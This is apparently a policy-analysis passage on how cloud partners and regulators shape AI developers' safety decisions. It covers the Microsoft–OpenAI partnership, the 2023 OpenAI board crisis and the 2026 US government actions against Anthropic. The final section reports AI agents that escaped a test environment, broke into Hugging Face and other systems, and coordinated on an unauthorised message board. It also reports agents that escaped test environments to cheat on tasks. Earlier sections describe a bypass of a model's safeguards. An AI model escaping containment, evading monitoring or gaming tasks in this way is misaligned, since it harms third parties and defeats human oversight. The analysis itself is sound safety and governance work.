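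OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's power over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. The CMA redacted the details. OpenAI was trying to loosen the exclusive hosting terms at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise its dependence. But the CMA also found support for the claim in Microsoft's documents.

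Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity in January 2025, six weeks before the decision, and the CMA cited the change as a reason for finding no control. Foxglove, a British campaign group, said big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, warned that it concerned only jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership was harmless.

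### Google's stake in the American search case

American courts came closer than either regulator to breaking up one of the partnerships. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with its search engine, including Anthropic. Anthropic asked the court to let Google keep its stake. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a changing industry, and asked for advance notice of future investments instead.

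In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine or its Gemini app, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser or its shares in Anthropic. Google was therefore able to invest billions more in Anthropic in 2026.

Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic would have both strengthened and weakened Google's power over safety. A fall in Anthropic's value would no longer have hurt Google, which was the largest part of what it stood to lose by leaving, so its threat to stop hosting Anthropic would have become more believable. But Google would also have lost its main reason to want a rival to succeed, giving Anthropic even more reason to doubt any safety explanation Google gave.

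### Why a safety veto would attract regulators

Competition regulators treat a partner's influence over a developer as a possible harm. The same influence could be useful when a developer behaves unsafely, particularly if it comes from formal rights. A director can vote against releasing a dangerous model without costing the partner any hosting revenue, and the developer would easily believe a threat to do so. A partner with no votes and no board seat has to apply pressure through its commercial relationship instead, which costs it money.

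The CMA's criteria make it hard to keep the useful part of this influence and remove the rest. One sign of influence is that a company becomes less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with its investor. If Anthropic delayed a model because it feared Google's reaction, the delay would be evidence of influence. A contractual right for Google to veto unsafe releases would be stronger evidence, since the CMA looked specifically for terms that required Google's consent.

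However, a finding of material influence only allows the CMA to ask whether a partnership would substantially reduce competition; it does not make the partnership illegal. Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI for more than five years without losing any right through a CMA decision. A company that wanted a safety veto badly enough could have accepted the risk of an inquiry.

Regulators are also probably not the main reason partners lack formal rights. Amazon and Google agreed their first multibillion-dollar investments in Anthropic in 2023, before the CMA or the FTC had opened an inquiry into any of these partnerships. Anthropic had its own reasons to keep votes away from companies that compete with it. Microsoft had lost its right to appoint a director by January 2023, well before the CMA began to ask questions. The clearest case of regulatory pressure is Microsoft's decision to give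 up its observer seat in July 2024, which Reuters and the Wall Street Journal linked to antitrust scrutiny in reports that FTC staff cited.

Regulators also have good reason to distrust a safety veto held by a competitor such as Google, which could use it to keep Claude off the market while Gemini caught up.

### Pressure without formal rights

The case of Microsoft and OpenAI suggests that a partner can have influence without formal rights. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's strategy and no director on its board, yet the CMA concluded that Microsoft could use computing capacity to exert "a high degree of influence". A cloud company with that influence could presumably demand a safety test as well as a commercial concession.

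The CMA's published examples of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI all concern commercial matters, though it blacked out many details. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. According to the CMA, Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives. If Microsoft had delivered computing capacity more slowly because of a safety failure, OpenAI might well have seen this as another negotiating tactic.

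This kind of pressure also works only while the developer depends on the partner, and both developers now have several suppliers. Google is left mainly with the right to be consulted, if the side letter is still in force. It could use that right to raise a safety concern with Anthropic's managers, but they could ignore the concern.

A narrow written clause might give a partner firmer influence over a developer without alarming regulators. For example, a cloud company could reserve the right to keep a model out of its catalogue until an outside evaluator had published a test report. The clause would limit what the cloud company sells and leave the developer free to sell the model elsewhere, so it would probably matter little under the CMA's test. But neither the CMA nor the FTC has ruled on such a clause, and it would put little pressure on a developer with several other ways to reach customers.

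## OpenAI's safety review board with Microsoft and the boardroom crisis of 2023

In 2021, long before any regulator examined their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to review powerful models together before releasing them. Their joint Deployment Safety Board gave Microsoft a say in whether a model was ready for the public, but the best-documented complaint about the process concerns a test that Microsoft ran without the safety board's approval. In November 2023, Microsoft had far more influence over OpenAI and helped bring back the chief executive whom OpenAI's directors had just dismissed.

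Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing AI company, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission with Microsoft's help. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026). The witnesses spoke under oath, but most had a stake in the outcome. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautioned that they were a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

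### How a model was meant to pass the review

Microsoft described the process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). According to the paper, the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a joint review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product. Staff from both companies wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. The write-up included the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes work by outside evaluators. Microsoft then separately checked each product that contained the model. The companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

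On paper, this gave Microsoft early information and a regular chance to object. The two companies had defined the condition fairly carefully but attached no penalty to breaking it. Microsoft did not explain who decided when they disagreed, or what either would lose by going around the board.

### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. These details come from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

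Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account at the Musk trial. She did not think this model had posed a significant risk, according to AIChief, but she wanted the companies to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Madhyamam reported that Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally. According to Windows Central, Altman had attended a board meeting without mentioning it, but OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

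Microsoft's account of its chatbot testing in India changed. In February 2023 its new Bing chatbot alarmed users by calling itself Sydney and declaring love for a journalist, and Fortune (2023) noted that people in India seemed to have encountered it months earlier. A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had been testing chat in India since late 2020 with "earlier models". That may well be true of 2020, but the statement did not mention GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw later denied the reports about the India test, and the company eventually confirmed them.

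OpenAI also warned Microsoft against launching the Bing chatbot too early, according to a report by the technology site IT Home cited in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. OpenAI reportedly urged caution in both cases, and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

There is no sign that OpenAI penalised Microsoft for the India test, and it was in a poor position to do so. Microsoft had the model, the machines and the users. The two companies had also been negotiating an investment of as much as $10 billion since the summer of 2022. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's money. With that target to meet, OpenAI was unlikely to start a dispute over a small test in a search engine.

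OpenAI's own managers may not have respected the process much more. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that company lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review. She said she did not think he had been telling the truth. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, calls the board "internal," so it is unclear whether Murati meant the joint board with Microsoft.

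A joint review can be useful if both sides want it. It requires staff to write down what they know about a model, and Campbell and McCauley could object to the India test partly because Microsoft had skipped a procedure the companies had agreed on. But the process relied on each company to police the other, and both wanted to sell the product.

### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four OpenAI directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to take over temporarily. The four were McCauley, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist.

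Murati phoned Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. Microsoft had no other warning, although it was OpenAI's largest investor and had obtained the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned that day along with several researchers.

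On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), which they could register on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and the OpenAI shares they had yet to receive.

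On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team. More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. On Monday Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*.

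On Tuesday Altman, who was negotiating his return, texted Microsoft's executives to ask about possible new directors. Scott replied "Strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella opposed both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he had objected because of their ties to competitors, GeekWire reported. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

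Microsoft's executives did not get everything they wanted. Brad Smith, the company's president, thought the economist Larry Summers would be "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him. OpenAI announced that night that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Meyer (2023) headlined his article *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

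### Which of Microsoft's means had force

Microsoft's job offer was the main reason the employees' threat to resign was credible. Employees who resign normally lose the shares they have yet to earn, but Microsoft promised to match those shares, which removed most of the cost of leaving. It estimated the total at $25 billion, or about $33 million for each of the 750 people who signed the letter threatening to resign. Once employees could leave without losing much, the directors had to expect that they would, leaving the board with nothing to oversee. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal but then backed Altman's return. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of mind "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported.

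The offer was believable because Microsoft would have gained by honouring it. In January 2023 Smith had projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire, and much of that return depended on the people threatening to leave. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but the worst would be for them to "go to our competition". Losing them to Google would have deprived Microsoft of the technology and strengthened a rival, so $25 billion was probably the cheaper option.

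Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing capacity. Musk's lawyers would have had strong reason to publish such a threat, and GeekWire's accounts of the exhibits do not mention one. Cutting off the capacity would also have disrupted service to Microsoft's own customers. The capacity still mattered because researchers needed a very large number of processors to continue their work, which made Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff attractive. OpenAI rented from no other cloud company at the time, so the directors had no other provider in place if Microsoft turned against them.

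Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models limited the damage it would suffer if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella testified that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had wanted access to the technology for that reason. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* quotes his boast from 2023 that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data. With the licence, it could have kept its existing products running while the new subsidiary developed the next models, so it could withstand OpenAI's failure in a way the directors could not.

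The directors of OpenAI's non-profit had the authority to dismiss its chief executive for neglecting safety. Sutskever had written them a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, and they relied on it when they voted 4–0 to remove him. Whatever Microsoft intended, its offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff made that decision impossible to sustain. The offer also helped to unseat McCauley, a director who had found out about Microsoft's unapproved test, though nothing published suggests that Microsoft wanted her gone for that reason.

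### The case for Microsoft

Nadella's defence is that nobody had shown him a safety breach. The directors had told the public only that Altman lacked candour. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*, Nadella testified that he asked board members for details but got no specific explanation, and that the public wording "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so deeply tied to OpenAI. He suspected jealousy or miscommunication. Asked at the trial why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, he said he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

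Nadella said his first concern was continuity for the businesses that had built services on OpenAI's models through Azure. He argued that the directors could have ignored his advice, since Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for it. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, he denied pressuring them to restore Altman. However, Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that he acknowledged helping Altman to return.

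Microsoft has a good defence of its motives. A partner cannot weigh a safety breach that nobody describes to it, and protecting customers from a sudden collapse is a reasonable aim. The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever, who both still worked at OpenAI, had supplied the documentation. But the directors' silence left Microsoft, the staff and the public to judge the dismissal by its commercial effects. If the India test was one of their complaints, a full explanation would also have been awkward, because they would have had to raise it with Microsoft, which ran the test.

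The defence is weaker on whether Microsoft pressured the board. Nadella publicly announced that he would hire Altman and his colleagues while the directors were still deciding what to do. This changed what would happen if they refused to reinstate Altman, so he didn't need to tell them to do it. Microsoft also prepared the subsidiary within about a day and a half of the dismissal, before it could have learned much about the reasons.

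A partner would struggle to enforce safety the same way. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff worked because they already wanted Altman back. Had Microsoft demanded that OpenAI withdraw a profitable model, few employees would have resigned in support, and those who agreed might not have wanted to work for Microsoft. The method would also cost far more now, since investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion by the time of the trial.

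### The observer seat and the veto

Microsoft came out of the crisis with little formal power over the new board. On 29 November, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat. OpenAI then let Microsoft send a non-voting observer, who could attend meetings and hear about plans early. This partly addressed Nadella's complaint about surprises, but an observer would not necessarily have learned of the plan to dismiss the chief executive on 17 November. Directors can usually ask an observer to leave the room, and the four planning the dismissal surely would have done so. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, after about eight months, while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

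Microsoft kept an older and stronger right under the 2019 partnership agreement, which required OpenAI to get its investors' approval for "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to its structure. Microsoft had put in 85% of the money, so it could effectively veto these decisions, according to GeekWire. In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to complete its recapitalisation and to receive a large investment that depended on it. Microsoft used that position to negotiate over its stake, its licence and OpenAI's cloud spending. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include choosing a chief executive or releasing a model.

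## The cloud partners when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026

In the OpenAI crisis, Microsoft stepped in to protect its own investment. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's partners came under pressure from the US government, which acted against the company twice. In February the defence secretary claimed that military contractors, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could not do business with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Press reports traced that order to a warning from Amazon.

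### Two limits on military use

Anthropic won a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in 2025, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Anthropic was the first of the leading developers to work with classified information, which it did through Amazon's cloud, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, later wanted to change the contract so that it could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

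The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. A senior official told CNN that a company doing so would insert itself into the chain of command and put soldiers at risk. The worry is reasonable for a military that relies on one company's model, although the Pentagon could have addressed it by buying a different one.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

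Anthropic had broken no safety promise, and the government was punishing it for keeping one. The partners' response is therefore good evidence of how they behave when someone wants them to drop a developer for being too strict, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a careless developer.

### What the Pentagon required of contractors

Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Gold, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*, 2026). Taken literally, this meant that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to either give up their military work or stop hosting Anthropic, reselling Claude and funding the company.

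The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was far narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. A contractor could still sell Claude to a bank but could not build it into a system for the army.

Even the narrow version was a burden for a company with Claude in its military products. Microsoft (2026) described the work in a brief to the federal court in San Francisco. The Pentagon had to change existing contracts to remove affected products, which included information technology used for intelligence, command and weapons systems. Contractors had to find and remove Anthropic's technology, rebuild their products and confirm that the new versions still met the contract. If no substitute was suitable, they had to request a waiver or a contract change.

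The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude but gave its contractors no transition period. Microsoft also couldn't tell whether it was still permitted to use Claude for tasks incidental to a military contract, or how other agencies would interpret the designation.

### The partners' announcements

Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and quickly concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Department of War. Google and Amazon took the same position soon after, according to Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban*.

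| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Claude stayed on sale | Bedrock | Vertex AI, Google's model marketplace | Microsoft 365, GitHub and AI Foundry |
| Work the partner excluded | Department of War | Defence projects | Department of War |
| Part in the court cases | Through a trade group | Through a trade group; some staff signed a brief personally | Its own brief, and through a trade group |

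The partners lost little from this. Amazon offered to help its military customers replace Claude with alternatives on AWS, so it gave up some Claude sales but kept the customers. Google could even gain, because the Pentagon was testing its models, along with those of OpenAI and xAI, as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

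Anthropic's direct loss was also small. Its revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in early March, according to Reuters, so the whole $200 million contract would have been about 1% of revenue even if it had all fallen in one year. Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store three days after Hegseth's announcement. Indirect losses are harder to measure, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

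The partners tied themselves more closely to Anthropic after the designation. Amazon's ten-year contract and Google's $10 billion investment both came in April, less than two months later. AWS and Microsoft were also using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, members of Congress complained in a letter to Hegseth that the designation kept the Pentagon from using Mythos on its own systems.

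All of this is what we would expect from L, the cost of leaving. Under the narrow order, a partner could satisfy the Pentagon by giving up a few sales, but would have lost billions by leaving Anthropic altogether. Loyalty may have played a part, but the partners had enough financial reason to act as they did without it.

Under Hegseth's wider version, Amazon would have had to weigh its military contracts, and probably its standing with other agencies, against everything it earned from Anthropic. Amazon sells cloud and AI services to more than 11,000 US government agencies. The partners did not face that choice under the Pentagon's formal letter, but Microsoft told the court that the government might still try to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic later.

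Some of Anthropic's backers worked to prevent such a ban. Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and some investors approached contacts in the Trump administration. According to Reuters, they reassured Anthropic of their support, but some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Reuters did not report that Amazon, or anyone else, had asked Anthropic to drop its limits. Some investors thought Amodei couldn't give in because he would alienate employees and the customers his stance had drawn to Claude.

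### Support in court

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Microsoft submitted its brief the next day. Microsoft asked the court to suspend the designation for existing contracts, mainly because of the cost and disruption to contractors. It noted that the government had publicly issued only one such designation before, under a related law and against a foreign company. Microsoft also supported Anthropic's two limits in substance, writing that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put machines in a position to start a war independently. It added that it believed the government respected this view.

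Amazon and Google kept a lower profile. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, wrote to Hegseth on 4 March to express concern without naming Anthropic. AppleInsider's *Feds call Anthropic supply chain risk, tech companies aren't happy about it* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the council's members. TechNet then announced that it, the council and two other trade groups had filed a joint brief in San Francisco, in which they argued that the government could not properly blacklist a company over a contract disagreement. The four groups filed another brief in the appeals court in Washington. Objecting through a trade group lets a company avoid putting its own name to a complaint against one of its largest customers.

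Employees of Google and OpenAI went further, writing in a brief they signed in a personal capacity that current AI systems could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reported 37 signers, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, while *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reported nearly 50.

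### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. The laws were 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a section of the military code, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from both main contracts and subcontracts.

In August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the designation under the military code was invalid and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once", and contractors that use Claude in federal work still face legal risk.

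The two courts disagreed less than the outcomes suggest, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice or that the military code requires a bad motive. But they held that FASCSA doesn't, and that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory update it. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent.

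The court treated a developer's ability to restrict its model as a risk to the military, even though the developer meant no harm. The same reasoning could apply to a cloud company that reserved the right to switch off a model after a safety breach, and the Pentagon might well ask the company to give up that right before signing a contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

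### The export order of June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards that passed risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

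At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order. Export controls usually restrict the flow of physical goods, such as advanced chips, to other countries. This order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality within a few hours. Its other models stayed on sale.

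The government gave no specific reason in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the weakness was narrow, because the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a method that broadly defeated them.

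Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the weakness minor, but some outsiders agreed. Dozens of security executives signed a letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, that described the ability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Some of them work for companies that use such models to find flaws in their own software, so they had an interest too. The government published no evidence to counter their claim. Based on what is known, this was probably not a serious failure of safeguards, so it was not clearly a safety breach.

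The models stayed off until the government lifted the order. Four days into the shutdown, Roytburg reported that senior Anthropic staff had gone to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order.

### Amazon's warning

Reuters first connected Amazon with the order through a single source. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* reported that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior officials that week. Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters.

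Two days after the order, Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) gave a fuller account, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. It reported that Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Jassy personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the order. The article also describes Jassy as a member of Anthropic's board, where Amazon has no seat, so its other details may also be wrong.

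Roytburg, summarising several media reports, wrote that the researchers had tested Fable 5 after its release and obtained information about software vulnerabilities from it. Amazon then took the finding to the White House. According to some reports, Amazon told Anthropic first.

These accounts agree that Amazon raised a concern with the administration between the launch on Tuesday and the order on Friday. They are weaker evidence that the warning caused the order, since they rely on unnamed sources and Reuters' source also mentioned other technology leaders. Anthropic confirmed that someone had shown the government a possible way around the safeguards, but did not say who.

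### Duty, rivalry or self-protection

Roytburg's charitable explanation is that Amazon's researchers may simply have been alarmed by what they found. It is supported by reports that Amazon told Anthropic first and by Reuters' suggestion that other executives were also worried. But if Amazon did warn Anthropic, it allowed at most three days to fix the flaw. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-security company Veracode who signed the executives' letter, told Roytburg that the normal response is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. Jassy also reportedly went to the head of the Treasury, although the Commerce Department oversees export controls. That looks more like a call to a powerful acquaintance than a routine report of a security flaw.

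If Amazon thought Fable 5 was too dangerous for the public, it could presumably have stopped selling the model on its own, but neither Reuters nor Roytburg mentions it doing so.

Some analysts suspected rivalry. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Amazon, as a competitor, "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group argued that Amazon is losing the race to build the best models, so a setback for the leader doesn't hurt it much.

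Hinchcliffe's argument is hard to reconcile with Amazon's financial results. Anthropic was responsible for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, and in June Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A customer who could not get Fable 5 was more likely to turn to OpenAI than to Amazon's own models. Amazon would have earned a fee if that customer bought through AWS, but the fee would have been small compared with its stake in Anthropic. Managers who sell Amazon's own models might have welcomed the order, but Jassy is responsible for the whole company.

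Self-protection fits Amazon's behaviour best. Once its researchers had found the weakness, silence became riskier for the company, because if someone had then used Fable 5 in a serious attack, investigators and customers would have asked why Amazon had told nobody. Amazon was also a large government supplier, and the Pentagon had spent three months treating Anthropic as a security risk. By reporting the weakness, Amazon passed the decision to someone else while keeping its contract and its shares.

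This explanation is inferred from Amazon's incentives, since the reports don't quote Jassy on his reasons. He could have been worried about both the model and Amazon's liability.

### Reporting to the government as a sanction

In March the government pressed the partners to leave Anthropic, but they kept selling Claude wherever the law allowed. In June, Amazon reportedly warned the government about Anthropic, yet it remained Anthropic's investor, host and reseller. The warning hurt Anthropic far more quickly than the designation had, even though Amazon lost only sales of two new models and any value the news took off its stake.

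A report of this kind avoids several of the obstacles a cloud partner faces when it stops hosting or reselling a model. Amazon would have broken its contract by wrongly switching off Anthropic's machines, but it probably breached nothing by passing on a finding about a public model, unless a confidentiality clause covered it. If Amazon had dropped Fable 5 from its catalogue, customers could still have bought it from Anthropic or through another cloud, but after the order nobody could use it.

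Anthropic had few ways to retaliate against Amazon, since it owes Amazon its minimum commitment regardless of its opinion of Jassy. That commitment makes Amazon reluctant to leave, and it also protects Amazon if it reports a problem and stays. Anthropic could share less information with Amazon's staff, but that would make later safety failures harder to notice before a release.

The main weakness of reporting as a sanction is that the partner doesn't choose the penalty. Amazon's researchers found a flaw in one model's safeguards, and the government responded with an order covering two models and every foreign user, including people from allied countries. Several experts who favour export controls on advanced AI found the order puzzling. One of them, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, told Reuters that it even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.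 A partner that expects a disproportionate response may keep quiet about a modest problem.

The government's response also depends on how it feels about the developer. After the June order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department. The Commerce Department may have acted purely on the technical evidence, but a developer on better terms with the administration could reasonably expect a gentler response to the same warning. A developer that thinks the penalty depends mainly on its political standing, rather than its safeguards, will put its effort into lobbying.

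The sanction would also work poorly as a threat, because no one has said which weaknesses a partner should report or what the government should do about them. Schelling's objection to vague conditions applies, because a developer cannot avoid violating a condition that nobody has defined. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Under such a process, a cloud company could send its findings to a technical office that applied published tests. The developer would then know in advance what consequences a partner's report could have, and could prevent a report only by repairing the model.

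## The cloud partners after the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Amazon's warning in June concerned a weakness that a hacker might have exploited. In mid-2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta actually entered the computers of outside companies or governments without authorisation. OpenAI's case is the clearest test so far of how cloud partners treat a safety breach, because another company suffered the damage and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had failed. Microsoft and Amazon were both selling OpenAI's models at the time.

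### What the AI systems did

The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out, broke into Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

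METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the attack together. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and that 700 had joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies.

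OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It had not given these internal tests the protections it gives its customers' versions. An internal team had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its importance. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Experts disagreed with the government about how serious the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 was, but nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI's safeguards failed seriously.

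### What Microsoft and Amazon did next

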